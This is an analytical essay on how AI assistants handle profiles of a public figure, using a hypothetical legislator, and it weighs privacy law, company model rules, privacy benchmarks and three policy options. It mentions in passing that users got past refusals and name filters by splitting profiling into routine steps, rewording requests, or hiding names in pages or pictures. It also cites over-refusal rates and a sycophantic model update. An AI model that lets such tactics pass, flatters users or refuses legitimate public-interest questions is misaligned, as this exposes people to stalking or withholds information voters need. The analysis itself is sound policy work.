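Suppose first that Lind sits in the parliament of an EU country. The user who asks about her is probably exempt from the GDPR unless he publishes the answer or uses it for his work. The assistant's provider would be the main target of any complaint, because the law places most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A search engine already has this responsibility for a list of links, and an assistant goes further by writing the sentences itself.

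In the United States, responsibility depends more on what the profile contains. Federal law protects online services from most liability for what other people write, but that protection probably does not cover sentences a company's own model produced. The First Amendment gives the provider a strong defence if the profile is true and its sources are lawful. If the profile is false, Lind could sue for defamation, but as a public official she would have to meet the demanding fault standard that *Gertz* left in place for officials.

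| Profile | If Lind lives in the EU | If Lind lives in California |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | She can object, and the provider would need compelling grounds to continue | Most or all of the facts are exempt, and the laws protecting judges' addresses don't cover her |
| Health | She can demand erasure, because it is sensitive information that she didn't publish | She might demand a correction of the inference, or sue if she could prove fault |
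| Building contract | A demand for erasure should fail because of her public role, but she can have errors corrected | The provider can repeat true facts about her vote and her husband's directorship |

The results in the European column match those from contextual integrity, mostly because the GDPR requires companies to weigh the interests on both sides. California law treats the movements profile and the contract profile in much the same way.

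Lind's European rights are harder to use than they appear in the table. She can ask a provider what information it holds about her, but the profile may not exist until somebody asks an assistant to write it, and she won't know if anyone has. A company that obtains data about people from other sources must normally tell them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A provider would surely rely on that exception instead of writing to everyone its assistant might mention.

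### What happened when people complained about chatbots

In April 2024 a public figure tested the right to a correction through a complaint by the Austrian campaign group noyb, which said ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers that included his name only by blocking everything else about him.

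In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a much worse error. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a Norwegian man, whom it named in full, had murdered two of his children and gone to prison, and the story included details that resembled his real life. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, has since taken over the case. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the Commission was still handling the complaint in October 2026. Jansen concludes that whether such an invention counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that view, a false diagnosis in a profile of Lind written as fact would count.

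In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission also opened an inquiry into whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The commission's report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate chapters on companies' legal basis for using data, people's right to object, and data minimisation (the duty to use no more data than necessary). All three are relevant to compiled profiles, but regulators have so far focused more on how companies train their models than on how assistants combine published facts about a named person.

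Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after a journalist received a false claim from ChatGPT that Walters was accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for the company. The journalist had quickly realised that the claim was untrue and never published it, ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, and Walters, whom the judge considered a public figure, had not shown the necessary fault. MacIsaac, the fiddler who lost a concert, may have a stronger case because the organisers believed what they read and acted on it.

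None of these disputes concerned a profile that was both accurate and dangerous. The obvious remedy for a false statement is a correction, but a provider that can't make one may have to block the subject's name. Blocking the name might be tolerable for the Norwegian father, because strangers have little need to know about him. But if a provider blocked Lind's name to stop the rumour about her health, voters could no longer learn about the building contract by asking the assistant about her.

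## What do AI companies ask of their assistants, and do the assistants comply?

Lind can complain to a court or a regulator only after the assistant has answered. Its answer about her depends first on how its company trained it. Several companies publish the rules they train their assistants to follow, and OpenAI's are the most specific about public figures.

### A mayor's two phone numbers

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told its assistant not to give out anyone's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch this rule off. For public figures, the assistant should still provide information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure", with citations where possible.

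In one of the document's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should give the details of the mayor's office. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant replies that it can't share private information, even about public figures. The user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, which the assistant should decline to give, whatever the user's reason. It may offer to help the user reach her through official channels if they explain why they want to contact her.

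In another example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation. It does the same for an answer in which the assistant plans to collect names from LinkedIn, guess each person's email address, test which guesses bounce, and look up homes on Chicago's property map. In a good answer, the assistant declines to share the private details and suggests another way to approach the company.

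The rejected plan is a case of aggregation, but it involves home addresses and credit card numbers, which are objectionable even one at a time. The example therefore gives a model little help with cases where each piece of information looks harmless on its own.

Most of Lind's eight facts look harmless. An assistant should refuse to give her street address, by analogy with the mayor's mobile number. The gym's post and the school newsletter are public and reveal almost nothing alone, so the rule seems to allow both. It also seems to allow the donation, the absences and the photograph, as long as the assistant doesn't write the word "ill". But OpenAI adds that whether information is private "depends in part on context". A model could treat the rest of the profile as part of that context, though one that applied the rule literally would check each fact separately and allow nearly all of them.

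The rule doesn't mention relatives either. It protects "people", which includes Lind's child but also her husband. He isn't a public figure, so a cautious assistant might withhold his directorship and therefore leave out the conflict of interest.

A separate provision lets the assistant reorganise material that the user supplies. In OpenAI's example, someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and refusing is a violation. The company reasons that transforming content the user already has adds very little risk. That is true of an alumni directory, but if a user pastes in all eight facts about Lind and asks for a weekly timetable, the danger comes from connecting the facts, which the user may not have done yet. The provision does forbid the assistant to infer missing parts of disallowed content. This would probably stop it from adding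 a diagnosis, though OpenAI seems to have written the rule more for content like bomb recipes than for information about charity donors.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in the August version about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, along with small edits, but none about privacy.

The version of 29 October was a much larger rewrite. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts. He found that the "red lines", which include a ban on helping with mass surveillance, were unchanged, but that OpenAI had rewritten its explanation of what the unbreakable rules are for. The new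 explanation puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse. For someone in Lind's position, the two aims largely overlap, because a stranger needs her address before he can turn up at her house.

The new text of OpenAI's Model Spec also uses the term "contextual integrity". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's example is a user who once told the model that she was pregnant and now asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh how useful the context is against risks such as the information reaching the wrong audience.

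If that sentence applied to searches about public figures, it would come close to the missing rule on combination. There is some basis for applying it, since 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that the new section covers retrieved information, files and tool output as well as memories of earlier conversations. A gym's post found in a search would then count as context. But the section is mainly about serving the user, and in the example the user is herself the person who needs protection, which is not the case when a stranger asks about Lind.

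The section also requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. OpenAI could usefully extend this rule to people other than the user, because a guess about Lind's health becomes dangerous when a profile presents it as fact.

日本時事新聞 reports that, under the new value of care, the model should consider people who appear in its work and follow the social and professional norms of the situation. Lind appears in her own profile, so she has some claim to consideration, but it's unclear whether the assistant should follow a librarian's norms or a private detective's. The rewrite also requires explicit permission for side effects that harm others more than social convention accepts, but the user gives that permission and may be the person Lind needs protection from.

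Another addition, which Mowshowitz notes, bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This could matter more for agents. The profiling agents in earlier studies avoided refusals because each model was given only one routine step. An agent that followed the provision would have to refuse to hand out such steps if it was prohibited from doing the whole job itself. Someone who splits up the work with ordinary software would still get past the provision.

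Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older privacy examples have the same weakness. Most people could easily decide whether an assistant should share a mayor's private mobile number, but it is harder to decide whether it should combine her missed votes with a photograph of her near a clinic.

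### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for users to argue a model out of. But they say situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and a model that follows the rules rigidly can then produce bad results.

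The constitution lists privacy among the many values Claude should weigh, along with others such as access to information. It has no example comparable to the mayor's two phone numbers. Claude should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and how much difference its help makes, which may be little if the information is freely available. By relying on that last factor, Claude could underestimate how much it helps someone find Lind's house, since most curious users would have given up looking on their own.

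A thought experiment in the same document fits her case better. Claude should imagine that many different people have sent the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit is large. The movements profile is the first kind of request and the contract profile is the second. Since Claude is choosing a complete response, the exercise also covers what the facts reveal together.

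Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles for choosing between two draft answers, and one of them favoured the draft with the least personal, private or confidential information about others. That principle would have steered a model away from giving Lind's address, but also from mentioning her husband's directorship. The newer text allows a model to mention the directorship, but it makes the result harder to predict, and someone who suspects that Claude revealed too much about Lind can't identify a specific sentence that it violated.

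Anthropic has also said that its training rules especially protect people who are not public figures. This makes sense for the woman on the train, and presumably for Lind's child. The rules protect Lind less, although she is more likely than most people to have a stalker.

### Rules for users

Companies also publish policies for the people who use their models, and these cover combining details and inferring new ones more often than the rules for the models do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans attempts to aggregate or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's policy bans collecting private information, such as health data and non-public contact details, without permission. Google's December 2024 policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models prohibits users from inferring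 private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. xAI's policy is the briefest on the subject and bans violating a person's privacy.

| Text | Combining facts | Inference | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's privacy rule for its models (2025) | One example, no rule | No rule | No rule |
| Claude's constitution | Left to judgement | Left to judgement | Left to judgement |
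| OpenAI's policy for users | Bans aggregating private or sensitive information | Bans profiling that infers sensitive traits | No rule |
| Anthropic's policy for users | Bans collecting private information, with no rule on combining public facts | No general rule | No rule |
| Google's policy for users | Bans tracking people, with no rule on combining facts | No rule | No rule |
| Meta's policy for Llama users | Bans collecting private information, with no rule on combining public facts | Bans it for private or sensitive information | No rule |
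| xAI's policy for users | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Even the strictest of these policies mostly concern information that is already private or sensitive. The gym's post is neither, so a user could argue that combining it with a thank-you in a newsletter breaks no rule. Unlike training, a policy for users is enforced after a violation, when the company can close the account but the user already has the profile. Grok gave out ordinary people's home addresses even though xAI's policy already banned violating their privacy.

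OpenAI knows about the mosaic effect. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes a report. In the system card, a safety report that companies publish with a new model or product, OpenAI warned that details about a person may reveal little individually but could give a comprehensive view of their life when compiled. It said it had updated its personal data policies for this tool and trained the model on new examples. But the general privacy rule that OpenAI published eight months later has no such warning. The omission is hard to explain, because ordinary assistants can now search in much the same way.

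### Checking models against their rules

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, and gives several reasons. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. Training can teach the wrong thing by accident, can't cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for the wrong reasons.

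In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, which the Model Spec prohibits. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this case to show why outsiders need to check whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. The researchers broke companies' guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated questions to test each one, and put the questions to 16 models from six developers. They then used the developers' own models to judge the answers, reasoning that a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by its own models. Even by this lenient standard, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

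A company can't easily dismiss a failure found by its own judge. But the test misses errors that the model and the judge share. If both applied OpenAI's privacy rule to each fact separately, the model could compile a timetable of Lind's week and the judge could pass it.

OpenAI's own test suite is meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models do better on it. OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by rules written after their training, and considers the rest real. A few examples per statement can show whether a model has roughly learned a rule, but not how it treats the 28 pairs among Lind's facts.

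In the system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI reported how often the model's answers to risky requests about personal data stayed within its policy. A model that refused every such request would get a perfect score, even if one of them was for the phone number of the mayor's office. A test has to include requests that the assistant ought to grant if it is to detect needless refusals as well as improper disclosures. Röttger and colleagues built such a test in 2023, called XSTest, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, some of them about public information on well-known people. At the time, Meta's Llama 2, running with its standard safety instructions, refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts outright. Current models refuse safe requests far less often, but a score that counts only improper disclosures would not show whether needless refusals had become common again.

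### Tests of discretion

Several benchmarks test whether models understand who should learn what. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) ranges from simple questions about how sensitive a fact is to practical tasks, such as summarising a meeting without revealing a secret that some participants didn't know. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 per cent of the cases where people would not have, and the model then behind ChatGPT did so in 57 per cent.

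Models also behave worse than their answers about privacy suggest. *PrivacyLens* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) turned each of 493 privacy norms into a short story, then into a task for an agent with access to tools such as email. The models did fairly well when asked whether sharing a detail would be acceptable. But when the models had to write the email themselves, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 in about 39 per cent, even with instructions to protect privacy. A company that wanted to know how its assistant treats Lind would therefore learn more by asking it for a profile of her than by asking it whether such a profile is appropriate.

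Training can reduce these leaks. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan and colleagues had models reason about who was receiving which information before they answered, and rewarded the results automatically. If *A* is the set of details that a task needs and *D* the set that would be inappropriate, the reward for a properly formatted answer was

reward = (share of *A* in the answer) − (share of *D* in the answer)

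An answer scores zero if it includes everything or leaves everything out, so the model has to learn which details to include and which to leave out. About 700 artificial examples were enough to make the models leak less while still doing their tasks, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark.

This reward partly suits Lind's case, because the same detail can belong to *A* in one task and *D* in another. Her husband's directorship is necessary in a profile about the contract but out of place in one about her marriage. But the reward counts details separately, and a profile that mentions the donation, the absences and the photograph can suggest a disease without containing any detail listed in *D*.

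These three projects concern secrets that an assistant receives while working for someone. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu doubt that surveys or laws can substitute for norms, and their doubts apply to tests of this kind. In a request for a profile, the information comes from the open web and concerns a stranger to the user. A model could keep its user's pregnancy private and still write up a legislator's supposed illness. The closest evidence on this comes from the profiling studies, where a Google model refused far less often inside the researchers' agent than Google's own research service did.

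### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and restored it. The other names stayed blocked for longer.

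Some of these people had good reasons to object to what ChatGPT wrote. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because it falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had reported the bribes. Turley, an American law professor, had found that it accused him of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. A filter stops such stories reliably because it ends the answer as soon as the name appears, whatever the model's judgement.

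But Hood was also the mayor of an Australian shire, and Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. A resident who asked ChatGPT about the mayor's record got an error message because OpenAI's filter withheld everything. In the company's own example about a mayor, withholding a public official's office number is a violation.

Filters also can't distinguish between people who share a name. If OpenAI blocked "Mara Lind" because of the rumour about her health, ChatGPT could not discuss the physiotherapist of the same name either. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list when that name was blocked. People realised that they could hide a blocked name in a web page or a picture, which might make ChatGPT stop reading. A filter that looks only for Lind's name might also miss a question about "the member for Lind's district".

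A name filter seems defensible as a temporary measure against a serious falsehood that the company can't otherwise stop, but it is a poor permanent solution when the person named holds public office.

### What gets past the other safeguards

A simpler weakness of refusals is that users can try again. Suppose an assistant refuses 90 per cent of requests for Lind's address, whatever the wording. If the attempts were independent, someone who worded the request ten different ways would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the address at least once. In practice they are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of the request will tend to refuse others. Still, a refusal rate that looks high in a test of single questions can give much less protection against someone who keeps asking.

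Developers can keep people-search sites and similar collections of personal data out of a model's training text. This makes the model less likely to memorize an ordinary person's address, and it does little harm to the model, which doesn't need those sites to learn to write. It protects Lind less, because details of her life appear in newspapers and official records that a developer would want to keep. It also doesn't stop an assistant with web search from finding her address within seconds of being asked.

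A company can therefore also stop its assistant from opening such sites during a search. That would cut off addresses from leaks or brokers, and the sources Grok appears to have used. But it would not cut off Melissa Hortman's address, which was on her own campaign website. Lind's movements come from a gym, a school and a property register, and no sensible list of forbidden sites would include all three. Blocking the property register would hide where she lives, but it would also hide sales like Cunningham's.

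Software can check the text itself instead of where it came from. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter* describes a small model that anyone can download to remove personal information from documents. It looks for eight categories, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates and account numbers. OpenAI reports an F1 score above 97 per cent on a corrected version of a standard test. This score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really are personal, with recall *R*, the share of personal items that the software finds:

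F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A high score requires both to be high, so the filter rarely misses a phone number or removes harmless text. But none of its eight categories covers an illness, a school or a habit. In a profile of Lind, the filter could remove her address and leave "leaves for the gym before 6:30 on Tuesdays". If it also treated her name as private, it would spoil the contract profile. The tool is useful for removing private details from a company's records, but deciding what a voter may learn about a legislator is a different task.

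A harder problem for all these safeguards is that a user can build a profile over several requests. On Monday he asks which classes Lind attends. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, he asks which school has thanked her for helping, and on Wednesday he asks about property held by her family trust. An assistant that judges each request alone won't notice that these harmless facts are dangerous together. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows what the user intends or will do with the answer.

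Small failures can accumulate in the same way. *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah and another group of colleagues, tested assistants with invented users, each with more than 100 personal details stored in the assistant's memory. For each task, some details were appropriate to reveal and others were not. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1 per cent of the details after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40, and the figure reached 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran each prompt five times. A test with one task per user would have missed nearly all of these disclosures. The details belonged to the users themselves, but there is no obvious reason why an assistant that occasionally reveals too much about its user would not do the same with Lind.

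An assistant with memory could notice that three innocent questions together reveal someone's timetable. But it would have to keep a record of whom its users ask about, and that record is sensitive too. A woman may have good reasons to look up her violent former husband every week, and he would want to see her searches. The company could limit this risk by keeping only a short-lived count of requests about people's homes and routines, without the answers. With that count, it would catch someone collecting the addresses of 45 officials. It would be much worse at catching a man interested only in Lind, because a reporter working on the building contract might ask about her even more often, and the man could put his third question to another company's assistant.

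## How should an assistant answer different requests about a public figure?

AI companies' published rules mostly deal with facts one at a time, so they give an assistant little guidance when someone asks for several facts together. Wikipedia editors, journalists and human rights investigators regularly face the same problem, and each group has written rules for it.

### Rules from people who compile profiles

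Wikipedia has the strictest rule on combining facts. Under its biographies of living persons policy, editors should immediately remove contentious material that comes from somebody's own synthesis of sources. They can't hint at such a claim either, for example through a "See also" link. An editor who placed Lind's charity donation beside her missed sittings would probably break the policy even without mentioning Parkinson's.

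Editors may not take personal details such as birth dates, home values and addresses from public records, even if the records are easy to access. They can give a full birth date if reliable sources have published it widely, but should give only the year if the person complains. An allegation about a public figure needs several reliable outside sources. If those exist and the allegation is relevant, it belongs in the article, along with any denial, even if the person hates it.

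These rules would have kept the suspicious sale of Cunningham's house out of his Wikipedia article until newspapers reported it. They would also keep out Lind's building contract, because the link between her vote and her husband's firm is a synthesis of two public records. Wikipedia can wait because it relies on reporters to make such connections first.

Making the connection is a reporter's job. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, says in its code that journalists have a "special obligation to serve as watchdogs over public affairs" (SPJ, 2014). It also expects them to verify information before releasing it and to let people respond to allegations. It says that legal access to a fact doesn't ethically justify publishing it, and that private people have a greater right than public figures to control information about themselves. Under this code, a reporter could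 use Lind's property record but would need a reason to print the address.

SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) reports that the association's members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93 per cent in favour. The code is still voluntary. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) quotes the August draft, which holds journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". By that standard, a reporter who printed an assistant's guess about Lind's health would still be responsible for it.

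The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a manual for people who use public online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, produced it with a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Under the protocol, investigators may collect something only if it is necessary for a purpose they can state and proportionate to that purpose. The manual says that public information can still raise privacy concerns, including through the mosaic effect. It also advises investigators to test several explanations instead of favouring one, record every assumption as an assumption, and check the source, the file and the content against each other.

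One of its requirements would not work for an assistant. OHCHR wants investigators' analyses to include identifying details only when these serve a direct investigative purpose and the people involved have consented. If an assistant needed Lind's consent, she could veto any account of the contract.

The rules on synthesis differ partly because different people can check the result. A reporter can phone Lind, and an editor reads the story before it runs. A war crimes investigator may have to explain the method in court. Wikipedia's readers can't question an anonymous editor, so they need a source that already makes each claim.

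An assistant can't phone Lind or testify, but it can show the user both records. This suggests a limit somewhere between Wikipedia's and a newspaper's, where an assistant may combine facts if the user can check the conclusion against the sources it cites. Under this limit, it may combine the two official records about the building contract but not the three clues about Lind's health.

### Three policies an assistant could follow

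Under an open policy, the assistant would supply anything that someone had lawfully published. The best argument for this policy is that it avoids mistakes that nobody would notice. Someone may eventually complain if an assistant reveals too much, but nobody will know to complain if it withholds the record that would have exposed a bribe. The policy also gives a constituent the same material that a political party's researchers could find.

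British press regulation partly supports the open policy. Oxford University Press' *News-gathering avoiding unjustified intrusion* explains that a regulator may be less likely to find a publication intrusive if the material was already lawfully public. But the regulator also considers other factors, whereas earlier publication is decisive under the open policy.

Under a biography policy, the assistant would look up single official records and summarise what a standard biography contains, such as offices, education and well-reported events. It would not combine sources to go beyond that. Many of the volunteers who had read their own AI-written dossiers would probably welcome this limit, since about four in ten thought an assistant should usually refuse to profile people.

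The biography policy also works when a user spreads questions over several days. If gym classes and schools never appear in any answer, nobody can collect them one at a time. The policy's main drawback is that the assistant would reveal the building contract only after a newspaper had done so, which might never happen.

Under a case-by-case policy, the assistant would consider what the combined facts in its finished answer reveal that the separate facts don't, whether that bears on the person's public role, what danger the combination creates, and who else it exposes. If the combination reveals nothing new and no single fact is dangerous, the assistant can answer straight away, and this would be true of most requests. Otherwise, relevance to the person's public role is a reason to answer, while the danger and the exposure of other people determine how much detail to include.

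Only the case-by-case policy would let voters learn about the contract while keeping Lind's weekly routine from a stalker. But it is the hardest for the model to apply, because the model has to detect dangerous combinations of details and will sometimes fail.

### Seven requests about Mara Lind

The table shows what an assistant would do under each policy.

| Request | Open policy | Biography policy | Case-by-case policy |
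|---|---|---|---|
| Her votes and declared interests | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Her husband's firm and its contracts | Answer | Refuse, unless the press has already made the connection | Answer, citing both records |
| A timeline of her life for a school essay | Answer, including any private dates it finds | Answer | Answer |
| Where she is on Tuesday mornings | Answer | Refuse | Give only announced public events |
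| Whether she is ill | List the clues | Repeat only what is well reported | Repeat her own statements, or say that it found none |
| Her child's school | Name it | Refuse | Withhold the name, but give the type of school if it bears on her politics |
| Everything published about her, for her security office | Answer | Refuse | Answer once the office has proved who it is |

All three policies let the assistant help with the votes and the school essay. The case-by-case policy matches the open policy on the contract, and mostly matches the biography policy on Lind's routine, health and child. Whether the case-by-case policy is worth the extra difficulty therefore depends largely on how valuable answers about contracts are, and on whether an assistant can give useful partial answers to the other requests.

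An answer about a legislator's votes should link to the parliamentary record. It should also give the date the assistant checked her declared interests, because legislators update them. It can report her absences without suggesting a reason. If the register of interests includes her family's house, the assistant can call it "a residential property in her district".

The question about her husband's firm takes more work. The assistant first has to check that the director in the company register is really Lind's husband and not someone with the same name. It can't ask her to comment, as a reporter would, but it can look for a comment she has already made. With some invented details, a good answer might read:

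> The company register lists Lind's husband as a director of the building firm since 2021. The parliamentary record shows that Lind voted for the hospital contract in March 2024, and the government awarded it to the firm in June. Her published declaration of interests does not mention the firm. These records suggest a possible conflict of interest, but they do not show that she influenced the award or broke any rule. This search found no public comment from her about it.

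The assistant would include a link in each of the first three sentences and use the fourth to tell the reader which part is an inference. It would leave out the husband's address, which some company registers include, and anything about his private life.

The main risk in the school essay is a mistake. The assistant has to keep the physiotherapist's marathons out of the timeline, and if reliable sources disagree about Lind's date of birth, it should give both dates, as Wikipedia's editors do. Dates can also reveal something private by accident, as they did for the volunteer whose dossier exposed an infidelity, so the essay doesn't need a list of Lind's former partners just because a gossip column gave dates for the relationships.

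A constituent who asks where Lind is on Tuesday mornings may just want to meet her. The assistant can give the times of parliamentary sittings and public meetings, and explain how to get an appointment.

A reporter investigating the Tuesday vote that Lind missed has a better claim to know about the gym, at least for that day. If the reporter already has the gym's post, the assistant can compare it with the voting record without revealing anything new about where Lind goes. It should point out that the post's date may be when the gym uploaded it, not when the class took place. If the reporter doesn't have the post, the assistant could mention a post that appears to show Lind at a fitness class that day, without naming the gym or saying that the class is weekly. But then it couldn't link to the post, so the reporter couldn't check it. This seems acceptable, because the reporter can still ask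 Lind's office where she was.

If Lind has announced an illness, the assistant can repeat what she said. If she hasn't, it can say that it found no statement from her or her office about her health, and offer her attendance record to a user who wants to know whether she is doing her job. It should give the same answer about a legislator for whom it found no clues of illness, because if it said "that's private" only after finding a photograph near a clinic, users could infer from the refusal that it had found something.

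The open policy would list the clues without naming a disease, which would protect Lind very little.

British press rules are especially clear about children. *The Code in full* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee) bars editors from using a parent's fame or position as the "sole justification" for publishing details of a child's private life. The press regulator, IPSO (2024), also tells editors that all pupils should be free to complete their time at school without unnecessary intrusion. The word "sole" allows other reasons, and a campaign by Lind to abolish private schools would justify saying what type of school the child attends. Naming the school could endanger other pupils too if an attacker went there.

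### When nobody can verify the purpose

Lind's security office has a good reason to ask for every published detail about her. It needs to find the gym's post, the newsletter and the property record before an attacker does, and persuade publishers to remove what they can. OHCHR recognises a similar use of public information to protect witnesses and investigators. An assistant following the biography policy would not help the office, which could leave Lind less safe. But an attacker could also claim to work for the office.

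Every request raises this problem, but it matters much more for some than for others. Let *b* be the average benefit of answering an honest user, *h* the average harm of answering a dangerous one, and *p* the share of users who are dangerous. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*, which means *p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

Suppose, on an invented scale, that *b* is 1 for both the contract and Lind's movements. A user who wishes her harm can do little with the contract, so let *h* be 2. The assistant should answer unless more than a third of the people asking wish her harm. For her movements, let *h* be 999, which lowers the limit to one in a thousand. If four in a thousand wish her harm, as in the earlier example about her address, the assistant should refuse. Knowing who is asking is therefore crucial for requests about her movements but hardly matters for the contract.

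A stated purpose could lower *p*, but only if dangerous users don't state the same one. Lind has a single security office, which might ask three times a year. If the assistant believed everyone who claimed to work there, people would find out and more of them would make the claim falsely. 27 impostors a year would be enough to leave only one claim in ten genuine.

An assistant that asked everyone for a real name, or treated anonymity as a sign of bad intentions, would turn away some well-intentioned people. According to *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes*, human rights researchers may use invented identities online to protect themselves and others, while journalists often may not.

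The provider could send the results to the security office's official address at the parliament instead of showing them to whoever typed the request, just as a careful bank contacts a customer through details it already has. An impostor would get nothing, and the office would learn that somebody had tried to impersonate it. In the meantime, the assistant could explain how to ask publishers to take material down, which is of little use to an attacker.

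An assistant can use a stated purpose to limit what its answer contains, even if it can't verify that purpose, and this is how OHCHR's test of necessity would apply to an assistant. A user who says he is checking whether Lind meets a residency rule needs to know whether the family's house is in her district, but not when it is empty. If he is lying, he has learned little that would help him hurt her. The assistant therefore doesn't need to believe the user, provided the answer would be safe even if he were lying.

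### Can anyone predict a judgement?

If the assistant judges each case, neither a reporter nor Lind can be sure which details it will give. Stricter rules would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't remove it. The Wikipedian's *Public Lives* describes a long dispute over Wikipedia's article about Jim Hawkins, a British radio presenter. Wikipedia had a detailed policy, but editors still disagreed about whether including personal information that public sources had already published broke the site's privacy rules. A company that adopted the biography policy would face the same argument over what belongs in a standard biography.

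British newspapers work under a code that deliberately leaves room for judgement. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) says that editors should honour the code's full spirit as well as its letter, to prevent loopholes. A rule like this could cover the combination of Lind's gym class and address even though no clause mentions gyms. But newspapers that follow the code also accept a regulator that can hear complaints about how they applied it. An AI company that relied on its model's judgement would need a similar way to correct mistakes.

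The company could make the case-by-case policy more predictable by settling a few answers in advance. Its assistant could always withhold home addresses, current whereabouts and the names of children's schools from users it can't verify. For everything else, the company could publish worked examples like the seven above, including requests the assistant should answer. Outsiders could then test the assistant by asking the same question about the business interests of legislators from every party. If it answered more readily about the opposition than about members of the government, that would be good evidence of bias.

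### Caution, power and private companies

Lind's party and the building firm can pay for researchers and lawyers, while a constituent may have only an AI assistant. A needless refusal therefore harms the constituent most, and a generally cautious assistant would tend to protect people who already have power.

*The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Berkeley Protocol ("OSINT" is short for open-source intelligence). It argues that the Protocol suits investigators who are building a case for an international court and must respect the rights of the accused, while journalists answer to the public and to the truth. Its example is the rule against collecting more than necessary. The criticism has some merit, since Stern could not have known that Cunningham's property records would matter before collecting them.

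But OHCHR also considers collecting too little as serious a problem as collecting too much. It acknowledges that investigators may collect too much early on, when they can't yet tell what is relevant.

To avoid favouring the powerful, the case-by-case policy should have a separate rule for questions about how officials use public power. The assistant should answer them unless it can identify a specific danger, and embarrassment or lost votes shouldn't count as one. This rule would still hinder some legitimate scrutiny. For example, a reporter who needed Lind's exact address to prove a point about residency would have to search the property register herself.

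Many people will also object that a private company shouldn't decide how closely voters can examine their representatives. A company still makes that decision if it adopts the open policy and lets its assistant tell anyone where Lind is on Tuesdays. It can't avoid the choice, but it can let other people influence it.

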